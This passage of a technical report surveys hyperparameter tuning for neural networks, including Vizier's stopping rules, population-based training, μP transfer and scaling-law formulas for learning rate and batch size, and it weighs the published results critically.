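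The second rule needs no statistical model. At a given step, Vizier averages each completed trial's loss up to that step and takes the median of these averages. It stops the current trial if that trial's best loss so far is worse than the median. Suppose three completed trials averaged losses of 3.4, 3.5 and 3.9 over their first thousand steps. Vizier would stop a new trial whose best loss after a thousand steps was 3.6 and continue one that had reached 3.45. Because loss usually falls during training, a trial's best loss is normally lower than its average, so the rule stops only trials that are clearly behind.

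Golovin and colleagues tested the median rule on an image network with 16 hyperparameters and an LSTM language model with 12. With the rule, the search was two to three times as fast as random search and always found the best trial, though they do not specify whether they measured speed in steps or hours. They also replayed many completed searches with the trials in random order, and the rule almost never stopped the trial that would have ended up best.

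These savings apply only to the compute used for tuning. In the earlier invented example, halving the 7 units used for tuning would lower the total from 83.9 to 80.4 units, or about 4%. The savings matter much more to a team whose trials use most of its compute.

### Learning from earlier studies

Teams often tune similar models year after year. Vizier can use an old study as a starting point for a new one by fitting a Gaussian process to the differences between the new results and the old predictions:

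new prediction = old prediction + predicted difference

If last year's study predicts a loss of 2.60 at some setting and a trial of this year's model there gives 2.50, Vizier lowers its predictions for similar settings by nearly as much. Last year's ranking of those settings mostly carries over, even though the losses have changed. New trials outweigh the old study as they accumulate, so a misleading old study harms the search only temporarily.

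Golovin and colleagues tested whether Vizier could use results from earlier studies by running 30 studies in a row, each with only six trials and ten variables. By the end, Vizier's gap from the optimum was 37% as large as random search's. However, Vizier could use 174 earlier trials in the last study, while random search started afresh with six trials each time. The test shows that information carries over between studies, but it doesn't measure how many trials a team would save. It also used mathematical functions that apparently stayed the same throughout.

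Google's caterers used Vizier to tune a chocolate chip cookie recipe with 14 variables, starting with small batches and using those results when they baked for the company's cafes. The dough sat longer in large-scale production, which made cookies with cayenne pepper unexpectedly spicy. Vizier adapted to the change, and the later rounds got very good ratings, but a change of scale can alter the effect of a setting.

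### OptFormer

Vizier's central record also let researchers train a search method on past studies. *Towards Learning Universal Hyperparameter Optimizers with Transformers* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2022) introduced OptFormer, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 250 million parameters. Its training data included about 750,000 Vizier studies, averaging 300 trials each, and 20 million artificial studies. The researchers converted each study into text containing its title, the names and ranges of its hyperparameters, and the settings and result of every trial. OptFormer learned to predict both the next settings and their result. Earlier methods that learned from past studies needed those studies to have identical hyperparameters, but text can describe any study.

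OptFormer could imitate seven search algorithms, including Vizier's. Pure imitation can at best match the original, so the developers added a second step. OptFormer proposes 100 settings, predicts the result of each, and runs the one with the highest expected improvement. With this step, it beat Vizier on 16 test problems based on real Google studies and 86 from a public collection. Without it, OptFormer did worse than Vizier. These tests used a statistical model fitted to old results instead of actual training. Chen and Song (2022) also report in *OptFormer* that it beat Vizier's algorithm in real training, when tuning the learning-rate settings of an image network.

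OptFormer handled only one trial at a time, which is a serious limitation for teams with many workers. The 2024 report still describes a Gaussian process as Vizier's default.

A later experiment gives a better idea of how much the record of past studies is worth. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *OmniPred*, trained a 200-million-parameter language model on Vizier's record to predict the results of trials. They then tested it on 1,000 newer studies. These were the average errors, as a fraction of the range of results in each study:

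| Prediction method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language model, past studies only | 0.68 |
| Gaussian process, new study only | 0.42 |
| Language model, new study only | 0.28 |
| Small neural network, new study only | 0.25 |
| Language model, past studies and then the new one | 0.21 |

Training on past studies helped the model only once it had also trained on some of the new study's trials. Even then, it did only modestly better than a small network that had not been trained on any other study.

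### Better models and less work

Google has published claims that Vizier improved the quality of final models, but few measurements. Golovin and colleagues credit Vizier with "notable improvements" to production models and better experiences for over a billion people. Song and Lee list Search, Ads and YouTube among the products it has optimized. Neither source reports the size of any improvement or compares Vizier's results with the settings engineers would otherwise have used.

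Some teams used Vizier to run more trials rather than fewer. One research project on recurrent networks, an older type of network for sequences, ran millions of trials, and Golovin and colleagues say it would have been impossible without effective automated search. *Perch 2.0* (2025) describes a model for analyzing animal sounds. Its developers trained 100 models, let Vizier use the results to choose settings for another 100, and then repeated the process for a second phase of training, making at least 400 models. Vizier favored mixing two to five recordings together in the first phase and little or no mixing in the second, a difference the team would have missed if it had reused its first settings. Without a comparison with random search, however, it is unclear how much Vizier contributed.

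A shared service probably helps most by saving staff time, because engineers no longer have to write search code, track results or restart failed trials. Song, Perel and colleagues state that Vizier has saved Google and its customers "a significant amount of computing and human resources", but they don't give a figure in hours or dollars. They cite a survey which found that only 7% of papers at two major machine learning conferences used any tuning method other than grid or random search, whereas Vizier had thousands of monthly users. This suggests that convenience matters a great deal, but Vizier was also the default tool at Google, so its popularity is weak evidence of how much time it saved.

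The total usage figures are harder to interpret. Chen and Song counted more than 10 million uses in five years. Song, Li and colleagues reported that by March 2023 Vizier had recorded over 70 million studies, 120 billion trials and about 14,000 users. That is more than 8 million trials per user, far too many for most to be training runs. Automated users create many of the studies, and some of these are just software tests. Other teams use Vizier for calculations that take very little time.

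### Did Vizier tune Google's large language models?

Google's papers on Vizier don't show whether it tuned PaLM or Gemini, Google's best-known large language models, either at full size or through proxy models (small models tuned in place of a large one). Song, Perel and colleagues write that Vizier "regularly tunes language model training", but they don't name the models or give their sizes. Vizier's recorded studies include some of transformers trained on LM1B, a collection of about a billion words, which is roughly a thousandth of the text used to train Chinchilla. Google also reports using Vizier to reduce the response time of language models, but this doesn't make them cheaper to train.

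Typical studies ran too many trials for teams to have probably tuned full-size models. The LM1B studies belong to a group of about 2,000 deep learning studies that averaged 176 trials. Under the 23% limit calculated earlier for a speedup of 1.3, each of 176 full-length trials could use about 0.13% of the final run's compute. That is enough to train a model with about 1/28 of the parameters on 1/28 of the tokens. Stopping weak trials early would allow somewhat larger models, but they would still be far smaller than the final one.

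## What does population-based training gain by tuning during the run?

The searches described so far choose settings first and then train the final model with them. Population-based training (PBT) trains several copies of a model at once and changes their hyperparameters during training, so the search itself produces the final model. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017).

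### How a population changes its settings

The copies start with different random weights and hyperparameters and train in parallel. After a set number of steps, the program measures how well each copy performs. In a common version, a copy in the bottom 20% then goes through two operations:

1. Exploit: the copy discards its weights and hyperparameters and takes over those of a random copy in the top 20%.
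2. Explore: the program multiplies each of the new hyperparameters by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random.

All the copies then continue training until the next comparison. In this invented example with four copies, the lowest-scoring copy takes over from the highest-scoring one after each round:

| Copy | Learning rate, round 1 | Score | Learning rate, round 2 | Score | Learning rate, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
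| A | 0.0100 | 12 | 0.0100 | 15 | 0.0019 (from D) |
| B | 0.0030 | 31 | 0.0030 | 38 | 0.0030 |
| C | 0.0010 | 24 | 0.0010 | 36 | 0.0010 |
| D | 0.0003 | 9 | 0.0024 (from B) | 44 | 0.0024 |

After round 1, D copies B's weights and sets its learning rate to 0.8 times B's. D then overtakes B, and after round 2, A copies D's weights and lowers the rate again. A's weights in round 3 have therefore trained at rates of 0.0030, 0.0024 and now 0.0019. This sequence is a learning-rate schedule that nobody chose in advance. Engineers can record it and replay it in a later run.

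Changing settings during training is especially useful in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own actions instead of from a fixed set of examples. A model that plays a maze game badly sees only a small part of the maze. As it improves, it reaches new places, so its training data changes and the best settings may change too. In one maze that required remembering where the goal was, PBT gradually lengthened the stretch of past play used in each update. The best copy scored 149, compared with 114 under random search.

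Reinforcement learning also depends on luck, and when one agent happens to find a good strategy, copying its weights lets the others use it. Jaderberg and colleagues separated this effect from that of tuning hyperparameters, using 20 agents on four game levels. Full PBT, which copies both weights and hyperparameters, beat random search on all four levels. On two of them, copying only the weights or only the hyperparameters did worse than random search.

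In one experiment, models trained from start to finish with the settings PBT had reached by the end of a run did worse than full PBT. This suggests that changing the settings during training matters. But the comparison is weak, because settings suited to the end of training may be wrong for the beginning.

### The results of 2017

The original experiments covered game playing, translation and image generation. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human translations, and the Inception score measures how recognizable and varied generated images are.

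| Task | Copies | Baseline | PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 three-dimensional levels | 40 | 93% of human score | 106% |
| Atari, 4 games | 80 | 147% of human score | 181% |
| StarCraft II, 6 small tasks | 30 | 36% of human score | 39% |
| English-to-German translation | 32 | 22.30 BLEU | 22.65 BLEU |
| Image generator | 45 | Inception score 6.45 | 6.89 |

In the games, the baseline was random search with the same number of copies and steps, so PBT's gains did not come from extra compute. The translation baseline used settings that engineers had already refined through extensive hand tuning and Bayesian optimization. PBT improved on it only slightly, but found a similar learning-rate schedule without that earlier tuning. For the image generator, the baseline was the best of several hand-designed schedules.

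These models were small, and each translation model trained on a single GPU. PBT also needed a fairly large population. It did worse than random search on two of the four Atari games with ten copies, but better on all four with 20 or more. Jaderberg and colleagues suggest using 20 to 40 copies.

### A shared service and a speech model

*A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (Li, Dalibard and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of PBT built as a service modeled on Vizier. The service divides training into short trials that each start from a saved model. A central controller picks the saved model and the hyperparameters, so the training code needs no information about the other copies. If a more urgent job interrupts a worker, the rest of the population keeps training.

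In a test on WaveNet, a network that generates speech as raw audio, the population-based training (PBT) service tuned only the learning rate. Each of five workers had 18 GPUs. At equal compute, measured as workers times steps, a population of five did better than grid search, a Gaussian process method and an evolutionary search. Part of this advantage came from not restarting training. The Gaussian process and evolutionary searches started every trial from scratch and stopped it after 10,000 steps, while the same compute let each PBT copy reach 40,000.

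After the same number of training steps, the population of five did only about as well as the Gaussian process method. A population of 20, which the five workers trained in turns, did best. Its learning rate rose for about the first 5,000 steps and then fell, so PBT had arrived at the familiar warmup schedule. Reaching a given stage of training took about three times as long with 20 copies as with five. The larger population therefore makes most sense if a team will reuse the schedule in later runs, which need only one copy each.

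### The bias toward quick gains

Like early stopping, PBT judges models by their current performance, which can favor a low learning rate even when a higher one would give a better final result. Models that lower the rate early win the next comparison, and the others adopt their settings. Soon the whole population has a low rate and can make little further progress.

Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, measured the loss in accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs. They ran PBT with 50 copies of an image classifier, then trained new networks from scratch with the schedules it had found. The new networks reached 71.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for a standard hand-tuned schedule.

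Their remedy, FIRE PBT, splits the copies into groups. One group ranks its copies by current accuracy, as in ordinary PBT. The other groups rank theirs by how quickly the weights improve when extra workers train them with the next group's settings. A copy with a high learning rate can therefore survive despite a low current score if its weights improve quickly once the rate drops. Schedules from FIRE PBT reached 76.5% accuracy, about the same as the hand-tuned schedule. But each 50-copy experiment took 200 TPU-core-days (TPUs are Google's AI chips), compared with four for a single run using the existing hand-tuned schedule.

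The bias can be easy to miss in short experiments. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, trained simulated robots with 32 copies. On a two-legged walker, PBT scored 3,822 points after 50 million steps and random search scored 3,309, but after a billion steps PBT had 3,870 and random search had 7,005. By then, PBT was behind random search on four of the five robots.

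One remedy uses four groups of eight copies, which compare results every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps. A slower group can copy weights from a faster one but not its hyperparameters, so a learning rate that fell too early doesn't spread to every group. This version scored 9,545 on the walker and did best on all five robots. It also improved results when every copy kept the default hyperparameters throughout, so some of the benefit comes from selecting lucky runs rather than tuning.

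Other variants replace the random changes with a Gaussian process that predicts which settings will help most. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) compared five PBT methods in *To be greedy, or not to be* and found that these Bayesian variants tend to favor quick gains even more strongly, and that no method did best on every kind of task. The proof in earlier papers that the variants approach the best possible schedule covers only the schedule that is best for short-term gains.

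PBT's results depend heavily on how long the copies train between comparisons, and the best interval varies by task. On one simulated robot, PBT methods did best with intervals of 10% or 33% of the run, and on another with 1% or 3.3%. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) starts at 1% and doubles the interval whenever progress stalls. At each restart, half the copies start from random weights. The others start from the best weights, shrunk and with noise added, which preserves some of what was learned while letting them move away from a poor solution.

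With only eight copies, this method beat random search, ASHA and a Bayesian search with short trials on eight image and robot tasks with the same compute. One Bayesian variant of PBT scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. That variant reached its score only after trying four intervals, using four times the compute. The tests did not include transformers.

### Population-Based Post-Training

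Reinforcement learning is now also common in training language models. It is part of post-training, which follows pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as math problems with known answers, and training makes successful responses more likely. These runs can be unstable, so they are a natural use for PBT.

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, adapted the method to post-training. They trained eight copies of Qwen3.5, with 4 billion parameters in most tests and 9 billion in some. Each copy had four Nvidia B200 GPUs and trained only small LoRA matrices. The baseline was eight independent runs with the same compute and hand-tuned starting settings, differing only in their random seeds. Most comparisons gave each method 66 hours per copy, or 2,112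 GPU-hours in total.

The rules for copying are stricter than in the original PBT because test scores are noisy and copying too often would make the population too uniform. The program compares members of the population after equal running time rather than equal numbers of steps, since some settings make each step much slower. Only members in the bottom quarter can change. If a member is slightly behind the leader, the program changes its hyperparameters but keeps its weights. If it is far behind, the program replaces its weights with those of a stronger member and gives it a mix of both members' hyperparameters, with some random changes.

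Suppose the best copy solves 60% of the validation tasks, and the standard deviation of the copies' scores is two percentage points. A copy in the bottom quarter that trails by between 1.2 and three points keeps its weights but gets altered settings. If it trails by more than three points, it takes over another copy's weights.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on logic puzzles (Enigmata), a mixture of mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following tasks (Nemotron), and two sets of tasks in which the model operates simulated apps (Gaia2 and AppWorld). These were the shares of test tasks solved in the last fifth of training. "Selected copy" means the one with the highest validation score, which a developer would normally keep:

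| Benchmark | Average, independent | Average, PBT | Selected copy, independent | Selected copy, PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata, 4B | 75.4% | 77.6% | 78.0% | 78.1% |
| Nemotron, 4B | 49.3% | 60.6% | 56.8% | 62.0% |
| Nemotron, 9B | 55.0% | 63.8% | 59.4% | 64.1% |
| AppWorld normal, 4B | 77.0% | 84.7% | 78.5% | 86.9% |
| AppWorld challenge, 4B | 56.8% | 63.2% | 68.4% | 64.2% |

The population also had the higher average on Gaia2, where both methods used the 9-billion-parameter model and 90 hours per copy. But averages favor PBT, because it replaces weak copies with strong ones. The selected copy matters more to a developer who needs one model, and PBT's results for that copy range from a gain of 8.4 points to a loss of 4.1. Some of that range is noise, since AppWorld had only 55 validation tasks, and on its challenge test the PBT copy with the lowest validation score did better than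 the one with the highest.

A fairer comparison is with a small random search, in which the eight runs start from the same varied settings as the population but never copy or change anything afterward. On Nemotron with the smaller model, the run selected from the random search solved 60.0% of the test tasks. PBT solved 62.0%, and a repeat with another seed solved 60.1%. So on that benchmark, PBT gained little over random search for someone who wanted only the best model. On the two AppWorld tests, it gained 13 to 14 points.

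The clearest benefit appeared when training started from bad settings. Xu and colleagues doubled the learning rate on Enigmata, allowed larger changes to the model in each update and made the batches smaller. The independent runs improved at first and then collapsed, ending at 40.9% on average. Copying weights between runs without changing any settings reached 70.1%. Full PBT reached 76.4%, slightly above the 75.4% average for independent runs with hand-tuned settings.

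PBT could therefore replace much of the manual tuning that found the good settings through a series of trial runs. Engineers would still have to choose a sensible range for each hyperparameter. The bad starting settings all lay within such ranges.

In the run that started from hand-tuned settings, the learning rate rose early and fell later, while the number of attempts at each task tended to grow. More attempts give a more reliable estimate of which responses work but take longer, so the population moved from fast, noisy updates to slower, more precise ones. On Nemotron, the researchers combined the population's final settings into one fixed configuration. Eight new runs with it beat the original independent runs but not PBT. Changing the settings during training without copying weights averaged 52.2%, compared with 60.6% for the full method, so much of the gain depended on copying weights.

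### Why the largest pretraining runs use one copy

PBT with N copies takes about as long as a single run if there are enough chips, but it uses N times the compute. If an ordinary run uses compute F and PBT reaches the same loss in 1/s as many steps, PBT uses NF/s in total. With eight copies, it therefore uses less compute than a single run only if it needs fewer than an eighth of the steps.

A developer could instead spend the extra compute on one larger run. At the usual exponent of 0.05, eight times the compute lowers the loss by about 10%. In the earlier learning-rate tests on a 610-million-parameter model, going from the worst rate to the best under linear decay lowered the loss by only about 5%. Even a developer who started with that worst rate would gain more from one larger run than from eight copies.

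Pretraining suits PBT less well for two other reasons. The text doesn't change as the model improves, so there is less need to adapt the settings to new data. Good pretraining schedules also tend to keep the learning rate fairly high for much of the run, and PBT works against this because it selects for quick gains.

Running eight copies is easier in post-training than in pretraining, at least at the scale Xu and colleagues tested, because the copies share one pretrained model and each used only 264 GPU-hours. Post-training results also vary more between runs. With the 9-billion-parameter model on Nemotron, the independent run with the highest validation score solved 59.4% of test tasks and the one with the lowest solved 48.6%, although both had identical settings. A careful team might therefore train several copies anyway, in which case PBT adds almost no compute. If a post-training run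 grew to the size of a pretraining run, however, finding the compute for eight copies would be just as hard, and tuning a smaller model instead would become more attractive.

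## How are settings chosen for a model too large to train twice?

A developer that can do only one full-size run has to use smaller runs to choose its settings. The usual approach is hyperparameter transfer, which means tuning a small proxy model and carrying its settings over to the large one. Copying the settings unchanged often fails, because the best learning rate depends on model size. Some developers therefore use scaling rules that keep the best settings nearly constant as the model grows. Others train many small models, fit a formula to their best settings and use it to predict the settings for the large one.

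### Why a wider network needs a lower learning rate

The width of a network is the number of values each layer passes to the next. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, trained simple image networks with widths from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten over that range. The widest network trained very badly or diverged at the narrowest network's best rate. Transformers had the same problem.

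The cause lies in how a layer adds up its inputs. Each output y of a hidden layer is a weighted sum of n inputs, where n is the width:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Ordinary initialization compensates by giving the weights a typical size of 1/√n, which keeps y at about 1 at any width.

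The changes made in training do not cancel. If a higher y would reduce the loss, the optimizer raises the weights on positive inputs and lowers the weights on negative ones, so every change pushes y upward. AdamW moves each weight by about the learning rate η. With inputs of about size 1, a single step therefore changes y by about

Δy ≈ nη

With a learning rate of 0.001, the results at the two widths are very different:

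| Width | Learning rate for hidden layers | Change in y from one step |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.001 | 0.26 |
| 8,192 | 0.001 | 8.2 |
| 8,192 | 0.001/32 ≈ 0.00003 | 0.26 |

A change of 8.2 is much larger than the output's starting value of about 1. Dividing the learning rate by 32, the ratio of the widths, brings the change back to its original size. These figures assume that all the changes line up perfectly, which is only approximately true in real training. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) describes a large 2024 study that questioned this assumption and arrived at different scaling rules that worked no worse in practice.

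### The rules of μP

Maximal update parametrization (μP) applies this reasoning to the whole network. Each update should change every layer's output by an amount that does not depend on width. The rules differ between layers because not every layer adds up n inputs. The embedding layer turns each token into a list of n numbers by looking up one row of a table. A step of size η changes each of those numbers by about η at any width, so the layer's learning rate should not change with width.

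For Adam, the optimizer that AdamW extends, the main rules are:

| Part of the network | Learning rate | Variance of initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | constant | constant |
| Hidden layers | proportional to 1/n | proportional to 1/n |
| Output layer | proportional to 1/n | proportional to 1/n² |

Ordinary scaling uses one learning rate for the embeddings, hidden layers and output layer. In a very wide network, a rate low enough for the hidden and output layers leaves the embeddings almost untrained. This is why a transformer of width 8,192 reached a lower loss with μP than with ordinary scaling, even after Yang and colleagues had tuned the ordinary version's learning rate directly.

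The embedding layer may account for most of μP's benefit. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that lowering this layer's learning rate in proportion to width slows training drastically and makes it unstable, especially early on. In image networks, ordinary scaling transferred settings as well as μP once the input layer's learning rate was held constant across widths. Changing the output layer's initialization made little difference.

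Theory explains why update size should not depend on width, but it does not fully explain why the best settings stop changing as width grows while the loss keeps improving. Yang and colleagues called this a puzzle. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) notes that the first formal proof of transfer across width covers only linear networks.

### Tuning GPT-3 with a 40-million-parameter model

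In a procedure they called μTransfer, Yang and colleagues apply μP to the large model, tune a narrow version of it, and copy the settings to the large one. Their largest test used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They reduced its width from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million parameters, and ran a random search on this narrow model. The search took 7% of the compute needed to pretrain the large model.

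The final model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model retrained with GPT-3's original settings. On a set of benchmarks, the μTransfer model was comparable to the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 but did worse than the retrained model on some tests.

By the earlier formula, tuning that uses 7% of the training compute saves compute overall if the speedup exceeds about 1.08. A loss 2.5% lower would normally correspond to a much larger speedup, but the two runs differed in other ways. The retrained baseline used absolute attention, an older way of representing the positions of tokens, while the μTransfer model used relative attention. Yang and colleagues discovered this mistake only after the experiments had ended. They also trained their model with 32-bit numbers because it kept diverging with the 16-bit numbers used for the baseline. The test shows that settings from a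 model 168 times smaller can work well, but because of these differences we don't know how much of the lower loss came from those settings.

A smaller translation experiment gives a fairer comparison because μTransfer and direct tuning had the same tuning compute. That was enough for five random trials on the full 40-million-parameter model or 64 on a version a quarter as wide. Yang and colleagues repeated each search 25 times. The median score was 35.33 BLEU with μTransfer and 35.00 with direct tuning. The methods differed more in reliability, as the bottom quarter of searches scored 33.62 or lower with direct tuning and 35.27 or lower with μTransfer. Copying settings from the small model without μP made training diverge.

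Tuning takes up a larger share of total compute when the final model is small. To tune BERT-large, an older language model with 350 million parameters, Yang and colleagues tested 256 combinations of settings on a 13-million-parameter proxy. The settings they found lowered BERT-large's loss from 1.731 to 1.683, but the search took about as much compute as pretraining the model once. The same search also supplied settings for the smaller BERT-base, and it would have taken no more compute if the final model had been a hundred times larger.

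### Settings that need other rules

The original μTransfer covers the learning rate and its schedule, Adam's averaging constants, the size of the initial weights and fixed multipliers inside the network. It does not cover weight decay or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Both help prevent overfitting, and the right amount of each depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model.

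Later versions of μP include a rule for weight decay. When the hidden layers' learning rate η falls by a factor of 32, the rule multiplies the decay strength λ by 32 to keep the product ηλ constant.

Transfer between models with different numbers of layers is less reliable. Yang and colleagues found that the learning rate usually carried over but the best size for the initial weights did not, and in one common type of transformer, transfer across depth failed altogether. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* reports that researchers still disagree about when it works. A later set of rules, CompleteP, addresses the problem by shrinking the contribution of each layer as the network gets deeper:

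new value = old value + (layer's output)/m^α

Here m is the model's depth divided by the proxy's. With α = 1, doubling the number of layers halves each layer's contribution. In the paper that introduced CompleteP, hyperparameters transferred less well with α = 0.5 than with α = 1. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) reports that both values worked in tests at Apple.

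They also added rules for batch size and training length. If the batch grows by a factor b and the number of training tokens by a factor d, the learning rate and weight decay both change by

√(b/d)

Quadrupling the batch size alone doubles both settings. Training on 16 times as many tokens with the same batch size cuts both to a quarter. The number of steps is proportional to d/b, so if batch size and tokens grow by the same factor, it stays the same and neither setting changes.

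This rule came from experiments with one fixed shape of learning-rate schedule, and the best shape may depend on the length of the run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested 4,842 schedules on a 121-million-parameter model and found that the best schedule for a short run was never the opening part of the best schedule for a longer one. A proxy run that stops early can therefore give misleading results even when it has the right width and depth.

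### Separate settings for each part of the model

μP already gives different layers different learning rates, but it derives them all from one tuned value. Mlodozeniec and colleagues investigated how much more they could gain by tuning each part separately. A transformer layer contains several weight matrices, for example in its attention block (which relates tokens to one another) and in its feedforward block (which processes each token separately). Each of these could have its own learning rate, weight decay, averaging constants and initial size.

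Choosing every value separately in every layer would create far too many hyperparameters. The researchers instead used one multiplier for each type of module and another for each depth:

setting = base value × module multiplier × depth multiplier

With 10 module types and 20 layers, this takes 30 multipliers instead of 200. When they later let every layer's learning rates vary independently, the results barely improved. Most of the gain came from differences between module types within a layer, and less came from depth. The main search had 79 hyperparameters in total.

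Random search works well for a few hyperparameters, and Lourie, He and Cho (2025) help explain why in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*. They trained 1,024 versions each of a small language model, a text classifier and an image classifier. In a region covering a third to a half of the search range, the loss behaved like a smooth bowl with random noise. If k hyperparameters affect the loss there and the noise is small, the chance that a random trial comes within a gap g of the best loss is proportional to g^(k/2). Halving the gap therefore takes 2^(k/2) times as many trials, which is twice as many for two hyperparameters and about a thousand times as many for 20.

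The 79-dimensional search was also difficult because the learning rates at which training became unstable differed between modules by orders of magnitude, and each module's limit depended on the settings of the others. Nearly every random trial diverged when the search range was wide, but narrowing the range excluded the best settings. Standard Bayesian optimization also worked poorly, because a Gaussian process usually assumes that the loss varies about equally smoothly everywhere, and here the loss changed abruptly where training became unstable.

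The researchers succeeded with a trust-region search, which looks only near the best settings found so far. It worked as follows:

1. Start from the best known settings and multiply each one by a random factor between 1/2 and 2.
2. Train a model with the new settings. If its loss is the lowest so far, search around those settings from then on.
3. After 100 trials without improvement, narrow the range of the random factors.

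Most trials stayed within the stable region because each started from settings that already worked. The loss had almost no false minima where a local search could get stuck, so a series of small improvements could lead to a very good result. The search ran up to 100 trials at once and beat a standard evolutionary method.

### A speedup of 2.3 that shrank to about 1.3

The proxy in these experiments had 50 million parameters and trained on 1.6 billion tokens. As a baseline, Mlodozeniec and colleagues ran 2,048 random trials to find the best settings shared across the whole model. Even with those settings, the model had to train 2.3 times as long to match the loss reached with separate settings for each module. Because the baseline was well tuned, probably little of this gain comes from a weak comparison.

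The researchers then used both sets of settings, without further tuning, to train a model with about a billion parameters. The paper reports the result differently in two places. A figure caption gives a speedup of 1.32 for a run that used about 600 times the proxy's compute. The main text gives a 27% speedup for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 26 billion tokens with 420 times the compute.

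The usual compute estimate gives a ratio of 422 for the stated model sizes and amounts of data, which is consistent with the figure of 420. A ratio of 600 would need a run with about 1.4 times the compute, or a different way of counting operations. The two reported speedups are close. A factor of 1.32 means 24% less training, while "27%" could mean a factor of 1.27 or, if it refers to the training saved, 1.37. Captions elsewhere in the paper label the same runs as having 7.2 billion parameters and 143 billion tokens, but that would take nearly 13,000 times the proxy's compute. The result is best read as a speedup of about 1.3 in training length at a little over a billion parameters.

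The search ran 5,000 trials and used 6,730 Nvidia A100 GPU-hours. The large run took as much compute as 420 trials, so the search took about 12 times as much compute as the large run. At a saving of 24%, a single final run would save as much compute as the search used only if it were about 50 times the large run's compute, or roughly 9 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens. The first 3,168 GPU-hours produced 99% of the improvement, so stopping the search early would lower that threshold.

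That calculation assumes that the speedup stays at 1.32, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that it shrinks slowly as models and data grow. They do not know whether this happens because the settings transfer imperfectly or because larger models benefit less from separate settings. The small size of the proxy may be part of the reason. In a test with a 483-million-parameter model, a learning rate tuned at 58 million parameters was slightly worse than the best one, while a rate tuned at 136 million was practically as good. A larger proxy might therefore preserve more of the speedup, but each trial would take more compute.

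### Predicting settings with a formula

The alternative to μP leaves the network's usual scaling alone and measures how the best settings change. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, did this on a very large scale at the Chinese developer StepFun. They trained 3,700 language models with different sizes, amounts of data, learning rates and batch sizes, then fitted two formulas known as Step Law:

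η = 1.79 × N^−0.713 × D^0.307

B = 0.58 × D^0.571

Here N is the number of non-embedding parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and B is the batch size in tokens. For a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the formulas give a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch size of 1.1 million tokens. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the learning rate by 39%. Doubling the data raises the learning rate by 24% and the batch size by 49%.

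The experiments used about 100 trillion tokens and nearly a million Nvidia H800 GPU-hours, and cost more than $1 million. To test the formulas, the StepFun team trained 120 models of a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, a combination they had left out of the fit. Step Law's settings gave a loss 0.09% above the lowest in the grid, which is worth about 2% of compute by the earlier conversion. Formulas published by OpenAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek gave losses more than 0.9% above it, worth about a fifth of compute. Part of that difference comes from the learning-rate schedule. Step Law assumes that the rate falls to a fixed, very low value, while most of the older formulas came from runs that ended at a fraction of the peak rate.

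Other researchers have found different exponents. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, fitted formulas for a European project that develops open language models. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, did so at Shanghai AI Laboratory. The last column shows how far each formula would lower the learning rate if parameters and tokens both grew a hundredfold:

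| Source | Learning rate proportional to | Batch size | Learning rate divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | N^−0.71 × D^0.31 | grows with data | 6.5 |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | N^−0.42 × D^0.09 | grows with data and model size | 4.6 |
| Zhou and colleagues | N^−0.22 × D^−0.35 | fixed at 4 million tokens | 14 |

The formulas seem to disagree even about whether more data calls for a higher or a lower learning rate, probably because of batch size. Ajroldi and colleagues found that the best learning rate fell with more data when they held the batch size fixed, but rose slightly when they chose it freely, because the best batch size also grew and larger batches suit higher rates. A developer who takes the learning rate from Step Law but chooses a different batch size may therefore get a poor result.

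Ajroldi and colleagues tested their formulas on a 1.7-billion-parameter model that they had not used to fit them. The predicted learning rates were off by 37% on average and the batch sizes by 22%. These errors are smaller than the factor of two between neighboring values in their grid, and the loss usually changes little near the best settings, as in the earlier learning-rate tests by Bergsma and colleagues.

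### Fitting the formulas with fewer runs

A new network design or data set may change the exponents, so developers may have to repeat these compute-intensive experiments. In *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search*, Chen, Ament and colleagues (2026) replaced the grid with a form of Bayesian optimization that estimates how the best settings change with model size, rather than finding the best settings at one size as ordinary Bayesian optimization does. Their program, developed at Meta, fits one Gaussian process to the results from models of all sizes. It then picks the trial expected to most reduce uncertainty in the formula's exponents per unit of compute.

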